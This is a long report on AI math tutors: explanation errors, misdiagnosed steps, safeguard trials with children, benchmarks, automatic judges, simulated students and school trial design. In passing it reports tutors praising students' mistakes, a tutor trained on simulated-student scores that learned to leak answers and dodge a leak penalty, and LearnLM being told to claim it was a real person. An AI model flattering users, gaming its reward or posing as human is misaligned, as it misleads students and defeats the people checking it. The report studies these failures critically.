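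A school could show the same alerts on a tablet instead of smart glasses. The software has to detect when a student makes repeated mistakes without asking for help, and platforms such as Khan Academy already record mistakes and help requests. A dashboard that lists only minutes of practice and skills mastered would not distinguish a student who is working well from one who has made five mistakes on 3x + 5 = 20 without messaging the tutor. The teacher also has to be free to respond, which is easier in a remedial group of six than in a class of 30.

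## Wrong explanations and harmful replies

Asking for help is useful only if the reply is right. Earlier tutoring systems usually gave correct replies because developers wrote and checked the hints in advance, though some mistakes got through. If the hint for 3x + 5 = 20 was to subtract 3 from both sides, every student who reached it saw the same wrong advice. But a teacher could report the hint, and a developer could find it and correct it for everyone.

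A language model composes each reply during the conversation. It might explain the equation correctly to 30 students and wrongly to the next, and a developer who tries to reproduce the mistake may get a perfectly good explanation. Developers can't list the possible errors in advance because they can't list the possible replies. The main failures are of four kinds:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
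| Wrong solution | The tutor works through 3x + 5 = 20 and arrives at x = 6 |
| Wrong diagnosis | The student writes 3x = 17, an arithmetic slip, and the tutor explains why 3x and 5 cannot be added |
| Agreement with a mistake | The student insists that 3x + 5 equals 8x, and the tutor praises the idea |
| Unsuitable content | The student types something sexual or violent, and the tutor plays along |

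### Wrong solutions

Early language model tutors often made mistakes on the way to a right answer. Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, had evaluators pose as students and ask five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview, for help with 30 college algebra problems. Of the 150 conversations, 88.6% ended with the right answer, but reviewers judged only 56.6% to be free of errors. Some errors were miscalculated steps, and in other cases the model rejected a correct answer. The researchers compare these figures with 100% for an older tutoring system, but that score was almost guaranteed because the system had generated both the problems and the answer key.

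Those models are now several generations old, and current ones rarely get such problems wrong. The gap between the two percentages still matters, because checking only the final answers would have caught about a quarter of the faulty conversations.

Newer models still make errors in everyday use. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that college educators had set up by writing instructions in plain English. A language model that the researchers had calibrated against human ratings found incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations. In 53.8%, the chatbot skipped a step that the educator's instructions required. Most of the chatbots ran on Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, when the researchers exported the data, but some conversations date back to early 2025 and may have used older models.

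The 10.1% is not an error rate for school tutors, because all the users were adults, five chatbots accounted for more than half of the conversations, and many of the chatbots answered course questions or helped with tasks instead of tutoring. If a school tutor made errors in 10.1% of conversations, a student would have about a two in three chance of meeting at least one error over ten conversations.

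Giving a language model the correct answers helps, but it does not guarantee a correct explanation. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), 70 statistics students took a mock exam and received feedback from a language model. The feedback contained errors, including convincing but wrong explanations, even though the instructors had supplied the correct answers.

### Wrong diagnoses

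A tutor that knows how to solve a problem can still misjudge a student's work on it. In *TutorGym* (2025), researchers asked four models from 2024 to judge individual steps in problems from existing tutoring systems. None did better than chance at recognizing wrong steps.

Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*. They used logic proofs because software can list every valid next step in a proof. They had seven models judge possible next steps in 516 half-finished proofs from a university tutoring system. All seven almost always recognized the best step, but they were much worse at judging wrong steps and valid steps that took a longer route.

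| Model | Valid longer steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

The figures for Llama come from a small sample, but they show the trade-off. A model that accepts almost everything confirms students' mistakes, while one that rejects almost everything unfamiliar discourages students who have found their own method. Cognitive Tutor also rejected correct steps it could not match, but it did so consistently, and a developer could fix the problem by adding the missing rule.

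The researchers always showed the models the expert's next step. Also showing them the rule and the earlier lines that justified that step made almost no difference. The models tended to compare the student's step with the expert's instead of checking whether the student's step followed from the earlier lines of the proof.

The study may exaggerate the problem, because language models played the students and each model judged steps it had produced itself. A model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands a rule will probably miss the same mistake when it acts as tutor. Real students' mistakes might be easier to spot, or just different. The newest models in the study also date from 2025.

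*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) used real students' work and a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, to study right answers reached through faulty reasoning. For example, a student working out (−8) − (−5) might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be −3 because there are negatives. The answer is right, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8).

Human raters had labelled about 21,000 answers and written explanations from Eedi's mathematics platform. Gemini recognized the faulty reasoning in 51 of 61 correct answers with faulty reasoning, or 84%. It also wrongly flagged 6% of correct answers with sound reasoning. Since sound reasoning is far more common, most of its warnings would be false. Among 1,000 correct answers, about 27 would have faulty reasoning. Gemini would flag about 22 of those, along with about 58 from students who had understood the problem.

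That is between two and three false alarms for each correct warning. Imran and Bulathwela estimate about four, but their calculation appears to treat all the other answers in the data as correct and soundly reasoned, although 38% of all answers were wrong. Either way, a tutor that acted on every warning would mostly correct students who didn't need it. Asking the student to explain a step would do less harm.

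Better questions would prevent many of these cases. Two questions produced 71% of them, because a common mistake happened to give the right answer with the numbers chosen. Replacing (−8) − (−5) with (−5) − (−8) would expose the mistake without any AI. Developers of older tutors routinely made this kind of fix, and it works equally well in a product with a chatbot.

### Agreement with a student's mistake

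A tutor may accept a student's mistake because it doesn't recognize the mistake or because it tends to agree with the student. The logic study cannot separate these causes, since the simulated students never argued. In one example, the student derived a statement that did not follow from the earlier lines, and the model replied "Great job" and praised the faulty reasoning. This is worse for the student than no reply, because the tutor has now approved the mistake.

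Language models also challenge students less than expert tutors do. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared replies from language models and expert tutors to the same student mistakes in 296 mathematics conversations. Human raters scored each reply on whether it identified and located the mistake, gave guidance, and made clear what to do next. The larger models scored close to the expert tutors on average. However, the models were more polite and generally less likely to press students to check an answer or explain their reasoning. Among replies to the same mistake, the more polite ones tended to get lower ratings.

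A tutor can be polite without agreeing with a mistake, and a discouraged student may need some politeness. But a reply can be so gentle that the student does not realize anything is wrong. "Great start! Now let's look at the left side again" might lead a confident student to reconsider 8x = 20, while another student might take it as approval. The older program marked the step wrong, which was blunt but hard to misread.

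### Whether students notice

Students mostly catch the errors that would harm them least. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), the errors students most often reported finding in AI replies were invented references and made-up information. The researchers conclude that students spot obvious errors in subjects they know but miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects. The survey could only count errors that students noticed, so it probably understates the problem.

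Experiments with students support this conclusion. High school students in the Turkish trial seem to have copied even GPT Base's arithmetic errors, and the graduate students who wrote hints with GPT-4 often overlooked the mistakes it had missed. Younger students are unlikely to do better.

Teachers can correct a false explanation only if they see it. Many of the educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) said they used language models to prepare material they could check before students saw it. They worried most about students using a chatbot without oversight. One teacher imagined a child coming to class with a misconception from ChatGPT and explaining, "oh, well, the computer said it."

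Warning students that the tutor may be wrong is an easy precaution. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, found that students who read such a warning asked for more help in a mathematics program. This is a welcome side effect because many students rarely ask for help, but students who ask more often do not necessarily catch wrong explanations.

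### When a tutor admits an error

Admitting a mistake seems to preserve trust, especially if a correction follows. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that undergraduates tended to keep using ChatGPT when it acknowledged an error and fixed it. An apology alone left them to find the right answer themselves. Meng and Lin (2026), whose study Adak and colleagues cite, likewise conclude that saying "I was wrong" matters most when a language model tutor makes a mistake. Explaining why errors happen may also help. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it err, but trusted and relied on it more once they knew why errors happened.

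More trust in a tutor is not always desirable. A tutor that gracefully corrects an error the student noticed may make the student less suspicious of errors nobody noticed. A tutor that gives in too easily will also apologize when it was right. If a student insists that 3x + 5 equals 8x and the tutor replies "You're right, I was wrong," the student learns something false and may trust the tutor more. Before admitting an error, a tutor should therefore check the disputed step independently of the conversation, such as by substituting a number for x.

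### Guardrails with 8,000 students

Rori's developers worked with researchers to test safeguards for the WhatsApp mathematics tutor on many children. In February 2024 they added a short GPT-3.5 conversation that encouraged new users to believe that ability grows with practice. Most of Rori's users are middle school students from low-income families in West Africa and Rwanda.

The software checked each message from the student or the model against a list of swear words, then used a moderation program to score it for categories such as harassment, sexual content and self-harm. If a student's message was mildly inappropriate, the software hid it from the model and asked the student to rephrase. If the message suggested self-harm, threats or the sexual abuse of a child, the software ended the conversation, told the student that a real person needed to look at it, and alerted staff. Conversations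 also stopped after ten turns. Before launch, 17 educators and designers tried to provoke bad replies, and the developers used the results to set the thresholds.

Between mid-February and May 1, 2024, 8,168 students had 8,755 of these conversations. The researchers found no objectionable messages from the model. The software flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 student messages, mostly for harassment or sexual content, and all 27 conversations with flagged messages deserved a correction. The researchers also examined 48 conversations with a message that came close to the flagging threshold. In 40 of them, the student had written something that called for a caution. The model responded suitably in 37 of those and ignored or sidestepped the problem in three.

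Even a model as old as GPT-3.5 could therefore keep a short, structured conversation suitable for children. But the topic was students' attitudes to learning, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the model's mathematical explanations are. The team separately evaluated answers to 51 open-ended mathematics questions from an online forum, without live students. Educators and designers preferred the answers the model wrote when it was given a relevant textbook section but not required to use it. When the model was required to refer to the textbook, they liked its answers no better than those written without it.

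The trial also could not test how well the safeguards handle a child in danger. The software flagged one message as high risk, but it contained violent language with no sign of self-harm. Finding no genuine case in 8,755 conversations is still compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 2,900, or 34 cases a month in a school system with 100,000 monthly conversations.

### Expert tutors checking every message

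The LearnLM trial in Britain had a stricter safeguard, with a human tutor reading every message that LearnLM drafted and approving, editing or replacing it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, describes seven weeks of mathematics lessons with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a student in the tutoring group answered a question wrongly, the platform randomly assigned them to either a human tutor or supervised LearnLM. Students outside the tutoring group got prewritten hints.

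Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted without changes, or 76.4% including those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Tutors made larger edits most often because of pacing. LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood, and one tutor described students who became frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question."

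Afterwards, tutors reviewed the edited messages and found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one draft, LearnLM treated the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. In others, it misreported the student's answer. The true number may be higher, because the review did not cover messages that tutors had approved unchanged and so would not count errors they missed during the lesson. Tutors also made about a third of their edits to improve "factual or contextual clarity", so they found something unclear or unhelpful in roughly 9% of all drafts.

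| Students who succeeded | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because students answered that question without having just discussed it. LearnLM with a supervisor did better than prewritten hints. Its lead over human tutors working alone is less certain, with a 95% credible interval of −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points. The comparison with hints is also flawed because students who cancelled a chat counted as having received a hint, and they may have been less motivated.

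LearnLM also received information that many tutors lack. Eedi's question writers had linked each wrong option in a multiple-choice question to a common misconception, and the software sent LearnLM an explanation of the misconception behind the student's answer. LearnLM therefore did not have to make the kind of diagnosis that was so difficult for the models in the logic study. A chatbot that sees only "I got 8x = 20, what now?" has a harder task and will probably make more mistakes.

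### Whether checking can scale

The trial did not measure how many students one tutor can supervise, because the tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and teaching directly. In a survey, 82% of the tutors named supporting several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. In informal simulations after the trial, tutors handled more simultaneous conversations with LearnLM than without it.

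If each of 30 students sends a message every minute and a human tutor needs ten seconds to check each AI reply, one tutor can keep up with six students, so the class needs about five tutors. Most students write far less often, so two might be enough. This would be cheaper than giving each student a tutor, but no school system could afford it for every lesson and every evening of homework.

A supervisor who approves hundreds of good messages may also stop reading closely, because errors are rare (one known factual error in about 700 drafts). A school could test for this by occasionally inserting a wrong draft and recording whether the supervisor catches it before it reaches a student.

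Using a second language model as the checker costs much less, but it may miss the same errors. In the logic study, Yasir and colleagues gave a second instance of the model the expert solution and had it review the first one's feedback, but it often repeated the first one's mistake. Conventional software is a better check for answers it can verify. It can confirm that 3x = 15 follows from 3x + 5 = 20, as Cognitive Tutor did, and the language model can then explain the result. People could focus on what software cannot verify, such as explanations in history or literature, and on a random sample of everything else.

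### Open-ended conversation with minors

Students can type anything into an algebra tutor's chat box, including remarks about a fight at home or a wish to disappear. A language model will respond to these remarks, and it may respond badly even if its mathematics is perfect. Older tutors avoided this problem because they accepted little except answers and clicks.

Some students treat tutoring software as a person. Rori's developers had noticed this before they added generated conversation, and younger children may be especially likely to become attached. The features that make a tutor pleasant can add to this risk. Human tutors in the LearnLM trial wanted the software to remember students and greet them by name to build rapport, but a program that is always available, never gets impatient and remembers everything could also become a substitute for other people.

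Students are probably less likely to become attached to school tutors than to general chatbots because they spend so little time talking to the tutors. In Tennessee, the median conversation after a mistake contained three student messages, whereas a student may talk to a general chatbot for hours at home. Trials of school tutors measure test scores but seldom attachment, so this comparison is inferred from how much students use each product.

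Schools can at least require a tutor to be honest about being an AI. LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, and its instructions included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. That was partly true because a human tutor approved every message, and students had learned when they agreed to take part that their tutors might use AI. If an unsupervised AI tutor claimed to be a real person, it would be a lie. Developers also have little to gain from hiding that a tutor is an AI. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, whether computer science students believed their tutor was human or AI made little clear difference to how helpful or reliable they found its feedback.

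Distress is harder to handle because the signs are ambiguous. "This homework makes me want to die" is usually a complaint but occasionally a warning. A filter that flags every such sentence will interrupt many students who are merely annoyed, while one that flags only explicit statements will miss some who are in danger. LearnLM's instructions covered rudeness in detail, but for students who were off-topic or lacked confidence, the model was told only to acknowledge their concerns and steer them back to the work. The instructions did not mention abuse or self-harm, so the supervising tutor had to notice any signs of them.

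Rori's software ended the conversation and alerted staff. Its developers thought this safer than letting the model generate its own reply, but they acknowledged that cutting off a child who has just asked for help is not ideal. They suggested connecting the student directly to a person or to a contact at their school.

The most serious accusations concern ChatGPT, a general chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that their son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it later encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families have since filed similar suits. These claims have not been proven in court. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death, and in September 2025 it introduced parental controls for ChatGPT.

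The suits are not evidence about tutors such as Khanmigo or Rori, which have narrower instructions and, in Rori's case, a hard limit on the length of its generated conversation. But tutors are not always separate from general chatbots. ChatGPT's study mode is part of the chatbot named in the suits, so a school that recommends it for homework is also sending students to that chatbot.

A school whose students use an AI tutor at home needs to know who receives an alert at ten in the evening and what that person will do. If alerts go to a shared inbox that staff open the next morning, a child in immediate danger could wait all night for a reply.

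## Testing a tutor before students use it

A developer can test late-night alerts by typing a worrying message into the tutor late at night and seeing who responds. Developers can also check much else without involving a child, such as whether the tutor recognizes a wrong step or gives away an answer when a user pushes for it. These tests take little effort and can rule out a bad tutor, but they can't show that students will use a good one or learn from it.

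### Five levels of evidence

Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 studies in their audit by the strongest claim that each could support about learners.

| Level | What the study measured | Studies with this as their highest level | Studies at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether one component or reply works | 12 | 100% |
| 2 | Teaching quality, as judged by people or software | 49 | 86% |
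| 3 | What happens next in the task or conversation | 17 | 31% |
| 4 | Learning gains among real students | 9 | 11% |
| 5 | Transfer to new material, or delayed retention | 1 | 1% |

Developers can reach levels 1 and 2 without students, and can attempt level 3 with simulated ones. Levels 4 and 5 require real people.

Many of the papers describe a benchmark or a simulator and were not designed to show learning, so the percentages are not failure rates. But even among the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measured what people learned. The levels also don't rank research quality, since a careful comparison of replies can be better work than a small, badly run trial, even though only the trial measures learning.

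### Solving problems and teaching them

A high score on mathematics problems is poor evidence that a model can teach mathematics. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on solving word problems, finding mistakes in students' solutions, and writing the tutor's next message in a conversation. A small model, trained to prefer hints and questions over giving away the answer, compared each message with one a human teacher had written. The score for this task is how often it preferred the AI's message. The table shows four of the models, all from 2024.

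| Model | Problems solved | Message preferred to the teacher's | Same, in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 46% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 66% |

Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between solving and teaching, but LearnLM had the best solving score and tied for the best teaching score. It is safer to conclude that neither score predicts the other.

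Adding a list of good tutoring habits to the models' instructions raised GPT-4o's teaching score from 50% to 82% but barely changed LearnLM's. A school therefore needs test results for the finished product, including the vendor's instructions, and not just for the underlying model.

The teaching score gives higher marks to replies that withhold answers. When the researchers compared replies by expert and novice teachers, their scoring model picked the expert's 84% of the time, so the score does reflect some aspect of good tutoring. But it would probably have marked down the immediate answers that worked better than hints in Cao and colleagues' experiment. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), a newer benchmark for kindergarten to grade 8, covers more of what teachers do, including setting suitable challenges, but it also scores replies rather than learning.

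Older tutoring systems offer a stricter test because they already contain the acceptable next steps for thousands of half-finished problems. *TutorGym* connected language models to 223 sets of exercises from three of these systems and asked the models to judge a step or produce the next one at each point in a problem. The best model on each system produced a correct step between 52% and 71% of the time. On one system, Claude 3.5 Haiku approved nearly every step, accepting 92% of correct ones and catching only 11% of wrong ones.

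Those models also date from 2024, and some of their errors may have had little to do with mathematics. The models read each exercise as computer code describing the boxes and buttons on the screen, and another language model had written many of the wrong steps. Current models should do much better. The method is still useful, and the study's fees to OpenAI and Anthropic came to little more than $730.

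### Automatic judges

Teachers can't read every reply an AI tutor might give, so developers often have a language model grade the replies. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition among more than 50 teams to build such graders. The organizers collected replies that human tutors and seven language models gave to students' mathematics mistakes, and people labelled each reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on four questions. The teams' programs then predicted the labels for 1,547 replies.

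| Question about the reply | Best F1 score | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it identify the mistake? | 0.72 | 88% | 74% |
| Does it locate the mistake? | 0.60 | 77% | 58% |
| Does it give useful guidance? | 0.58 | 71% | 53% |
| Is it clear what to do next? | 0.71 | 76% | 49% |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and, as used here, gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. It is a better guide than accuracy because a judge that always answered "yes" to the first question would have fairly high accuracy but miss every bad reply. The judges did worst on guidance, which probably matters most to a student. People also disagree somewhat about these labels, which limits how well any program can match them.

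The judges also made more errors on some tutors than on others. On average, the teams' predictions differed from the human labels for 20% of GPT-4's replies, 37% of expert human tutors' replies and 41% of Gemini's. A judge with such uneven errors can rank two tutors in the wrong order even if it grades a very large number of replies. Style may be part of the problem, since the best program in another part of the competition could tell almost perfectly which of nine tutors had written a reply.

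These results are from mid-2025, and newer judges may be better. A developer can test a newer judge by having teachers label a few hundred of the tutor's own replies and comparing their labels with the judge's.

### Harm over a whole conversation

Ordinary safety tests look for toxic or dangerous content, which is rarely the problem in an algebra lesson. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as harmful if it undermines learning. In one of its examples, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor suggests substituting 2 into the equation. An unsafe one replies that x = 5 and writes out the solution, which is correct and clear but leaves the student nothing to work out.

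The researchers defined 11 types of harm, including discouraging students from checking their own work, giving false information and encouraging dependence on the tutor. They wrote 3,135 single messages and 2,820 longer conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each designed to provoke one of these harms. In the longer conversations, the student starts with a legitimate problem and pushes harder over five to eight messages. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed fairly well with those of two doctoral students who had teaching experience.

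Averaged over 11 models, the rate of harmful behaviour was 6 to 11 percentage points higher in the longer conversations, depending on the subject. The paper's most striking figure, a rise from 17.7% to 77.8%, covers only one type of harm, which includes over-trust, dependence and emotional attachment. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because dependence has little chance to develop in a single reply.

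GPT-5-mini, the newest model in the study, changed much more than the average. In mathematics, its average rate across the 11 types of harm rose from 34% with single messages to 76% in longer conversations. With single messages, it exceeded 60% on no more than three types of harm in any subject, although Hazra and colleagues write that every model did so on at least five. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would have thought it much safer than the others.

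These figures don't estimate how often a tutor harms students in normal use, because the researchers kept only messages likely to cause trouble. The study also can't isolate the effect of length, because the longer conversations used different and more insistent prompts. False and misleading information fell from 61% to 12%, which suggests that the two sets of prompts differed in more than length. "Harm" here means a departure from accepted teaching principles, not a measured loss of learning. Still, only a longer test will catch a tutor that responds acceptably to the first message but harmfully by the sixth.

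### Simulated students

In a fixed script, the student's next message doesn't depend on what the tutor just wrote. Developers who want a simulated student that responds to the tutor usually instruct a language model to play one, sometimes giving it a description of the student's personality or past mistakes. They can also train the model further on real students' messages.

AI-played students can be convincing without being accurate. Annotators for *GeoDial* (2026), a collection of geometry tutoring conversations, gave them an average of 4.52 out of 5 for realism. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*. They removed a student's message from real conversations between tutors and middle school students on Eedi, and had a model write a replacement.

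When the real student had made a mistake, models simulating the student from instructions alone made the same mistake only 1% to 3% of the time. Models with further training on real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even GPT-4.1 with a summary of the whole conversation, including how the student would behave, reached only 19%. Models without the extra training also gave too many right answers and wrote too well. One wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." where the real student had typed "yes".

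Matching one student's exact mistake is a strict standard, since the same student might make a different mistake on another day. For testing a tutor, it would be enough if simulated students made the usual mistakes about as often as real ones. It is more worrying that simulated students give too many right answers, because this makes them too easy to teach. Suppose a simulated student turns 3x + 5 = 20 into 8x = 20 and the tutor replies, "Look at the left side again." A model that already knows algebra can correct the step at once, so the vague hint appears to have worked. A child who thinks 3x and 5 can be added will look at the left side and see nothing wrong.

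Matching students' overall progress doesn't solve this. In *TutorGym*, two language models reduced their errors with practice at about the same rate as human students. But the researchers suspect the models were mainly learning where to enter answers, since they already knew the mathematics.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built simulators of 60 individual learners in chess, English writing and mathematics. A small model was first trained on records from many learners, then a copy was adjusted to each person. The chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 given only instructions and the player's history. When a tutor gave advice, the simulators switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, versus 72% for GPT-5.4.

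The second comparison is limited because Yang and colleagues checked whether the simulator reached the right move after advice, not whether the real player would have. A simulator that always followed advice would get a perfect score, even though many students ignore or misunderstand advice. Adak and colleagues recommend testing how a simulated student reacts to different tutor actions. One simple check would be to give it a useless hint. If it recovers as often as it does after a good hint, it is no use for telling a good tutor from a bad one.

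### Rewarding the next right answer

Developers can also use simulated students to train a tutor. The tutor tries many replies, the simulated student responds, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Training will improve whatever the score measures, which may not be the quality of the tutor's teaching.

Suppose the tutor is scored on the chance that a simulated student's next answer is right. The student has turned 3x + 5 = 20 into 8x = 20. The student might get the next step right 50% of the time if the tutor asks what 3x means, and 98% of the time if the tutor says to enter 3x = 15. Training on this score will favour telling the student the step, even if the question would have prepared the student better for 4x + 7 = 31 the next day.

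*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that a tutor rewarded only for its simulated student's success raised that success by leaking answers. Penalizing leaks reduced them, but the simulated student then solved fewer problems. A developer who compared the tutors only by problems solved would have chosen the one that leaked more answers.

A tutor can also learn to get around a penalty. In the example, subtracting more than 0.48 from the score for stating the step would make the question score higher. But the tutor could then learn to write, "What is 20 minus 5? Put that after 3x =", which gives away almost as much and might get past software that searches for "3x = 15". Scoring the whole conversation, or a later problem, comes closer to measuring learning, but it depends more on the simulated student learning and forgetting as a real one does.

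Yang and colleagues' chess experiment suggests that a tutor can also become less accurate by training with the wrong simulated student. Chess players judged 75.7% of the tutor's replies free of misleading errors before it trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and 71.6% afterward. The score does not penalize a false explanation if the simulated student still finds a better move. However, with 74 ratings, the drop amounts to three replies and could easily be chance.

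Accuracy rose to 90.5% with StudentSim as the student. But that version's score also included a penalty for misdescribing the board, which could explain much of the improvement. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend testing any educational AI tool thoroughly with real students before releasing it widely.

### Tests to run before the classroom

Pisan's work on a programming tutor shows how to test with scripted students, and how the tests themselves can be wrong. In the first run, only 54% of replies appeared to stay within the limit on help. But half of the apparent violations were grading errors by a language model that couldn't see the course materials the tutor had cited, so the true figure was about 77%. Each repair then exposed a subtler fault. For instance, the tutor stopped writing code for students but told them in plain words exactly which symbol to change.

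Each run had only about two dozen messages, and the tutor finally passed the same scripts that Pisan had used to repair it. Even with new scripts, 24 messages without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 12%. Developers should set some scripts aside until the repairs are finished, then run those scripts many times.

The tests below cover failures that a developer or school district can look for before students use a tutor. Scripted tests cannot predict whether students will use it, because a scripted student always writes the next message. Students in Tennessee often practised without writing to Khanmigo.

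| Test | Failure it looks for | What a pass would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Submit real students' work, including wrong steps, unusual correct steps and right answers with faulty reasoning | Wrong diagnoses | That students understand the corrections |
| Send the same question 100 times and check the mathematics with conventional software | Errors that only some students see | That explanations are sound where software cannot check them |
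| Demand the answer for ten messages in a row | Answers on request, as in the Turkish trial | That students won't go to another chatbot |
| Make honest attempts but stay stuck | Leading questions that never end in an explanation | That the explanation comes at the best time for learning |
| Insist that 3x + 5 equals 8x | Agreement with a mistake | That the tutor will withstand arguments nobody scripted |
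| Change the student's record of past mistakes and compare the replies | Advice that ignores what the student knows | That the adapted advice teaches more |
| Get a step from the chat and enter it in the exercise | Mastery estimates that treat help as knowledge | That the platform can detect answers copied from elsewhere |
| Fail the same skill 20 times | Wheel-spinning without a change of task or an alert | That a teacher will have time to respond |
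| Type both vague and explicit signs of distress, including late at night | Harmful replies and alerts that nobody reads | That the tutor will recognize how a real child expresses distress |

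## Trials in schools: what to measure and on what scale

A tutor that passes every scripted test may still teach children less than the lesson it replaced, and only trials with students can reveal this. A year-long trial in more than a hundred schools is expensive, so a school system can start with a small pilot to find basic problems, such as students being unable to log in. It can then run short experiments inside the software, and only then pay for a large trial. Working in this order costs less and exposes fewer children to a bad tutor.

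### From a pilot to a year-long trial

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research in English schools, typically pays for a pilot in 10 to 20 schools before a randomized trial in 50 to 100. Many of its large trials have found no benefit. In its guidance on pilots, EEF (2023) gives two common reasons for such results: the programme had too little evidence behind it, or schools did not carry it out as planned.

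A supervised pilot tests whether ordinary classes can use the tutor as its designers intended. It might last half a term, with a teacher in the room and staff reading a sample of the conversations each day. It cannot show whether students learn more, because it includes too few schools for a reliable estimate. Before the pilot starts, the school system should write down what would make it stop. For example, it might continue if at least 70% of the assigned students use the tutor in most planned sessions, ask for changes if 40% to 70% do, and stop if fewer do. If a student writes about self-harm and no adult responds, the pilot should stop immediately, regardless of the other results.

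A pilot is too small to rule out rare harms. Even Rori's 8,755 conversations were too few, so staff have to keep collecting harm reports in every later study.

Researchers can use short randomized comparisons inside the software to choose which version of the tutor to test in a large trial, and to find out whether generated help adds anything to prewritten hints. The LearnLM trial in Britain, which randomly assigned hints, human tutors and supervised AI within the same schools, is a model for this. Every school has students using each version, so differences between schools cancel out. Under the assumptions in the worked example below, about 1,300 students are enough to detect a difference of 0.10 SD.

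These experiments can miss slow changes, such as students giving up on the textbook, and classmates with different versions can share answers. Still, the developer should redesign the tutor before anyone pays for a bigger trial if an experiment large enough to detect a useful difference shows that the best version does no better than prewritten hints on an unassisted test a few weeks later.

Deciding whether the whole system should adopt the tutor requires a cluster randomized trial over at least a school year. EEF's *Evaluators Guide* (2025) separates efficacy trials, which test a programme under the best possible conditions, from effectiveness trials, which test it under everyday conditions in many schools. A system-wide decision needs an effectiveness trial that is publicly registered and run by an evaluator independent of the developer. Two years would be better than one, since Cognitive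 Tutor's gain in algebra appeared only in the second year.

Before a trial starts, a school system should decide how large a loss it could accept, perhaps 0.07 SD, and adopt the tutor only if the trial rules out anything worse. The usual test of whether the effect differs clearly from zero does not suit a question about safety, because a small trial can show "no significant effect" even when its data are compatible with a serious loss. The school system should also look separately at the students with most to lose. EEF, for example, does not expand a programme after a large trial if there is evidence that it put pupils eligible for free school meals at a disadvantage.

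### What to measure

Adak and colleagues conclude that language model tutors can improve learning, but the size of the benefit depends on whether a study measures immediate performance, learning, retention or transfer to new material. A trial used to decide on a purchase needs several measures, because a tutor can do well on some and fail on another.

| Measure | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
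| Unassisted test | Work done with the tutor may reflect its answers |
| Delayed test, weeks or months later | Early gains can fade |
| Independent standardized test | Students may lose ground on topics the tutor does not cover |
| Use by every assigned student, including those who never log in | An unused tutor and a useless one both produce no gain |
| Logs of gaming and help-seeking | Copying answers and avoiding help need different remedies |
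| Results by prior attainment | A higher average can hide losses among weaker students |
| Harm reports | Test scores do not reveal false explanations or a badly handled crisis |

An unassisted test can also help developers decide which part of a product to keep. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system for a university discrete mathematics course that combined a chatbot with a tool for reviewing students' proofs. They concluded that chat alone may not reliably help students on independent assessments. They found no detectable link between structured feedback on students' proofs and worse results.

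One reason to include a delayed test is that a tutor's effect can shrink within weeks. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) reports on Guru, a biology tutor that 34 tenth graders used in 2011. Compared with classroom teaching alone, Guru's effect was 0.71 SD straight after a session and 0.36 SD one to two weeks later. Human tutors' effect fell similarly, from 0.66 to 0.39 SD. A school that gave only the first test would have expected about twice the benefit that remained by the second. In a year-long trial, the delayed test could take place after the summer holiday, when students have had no tutor for weeks.

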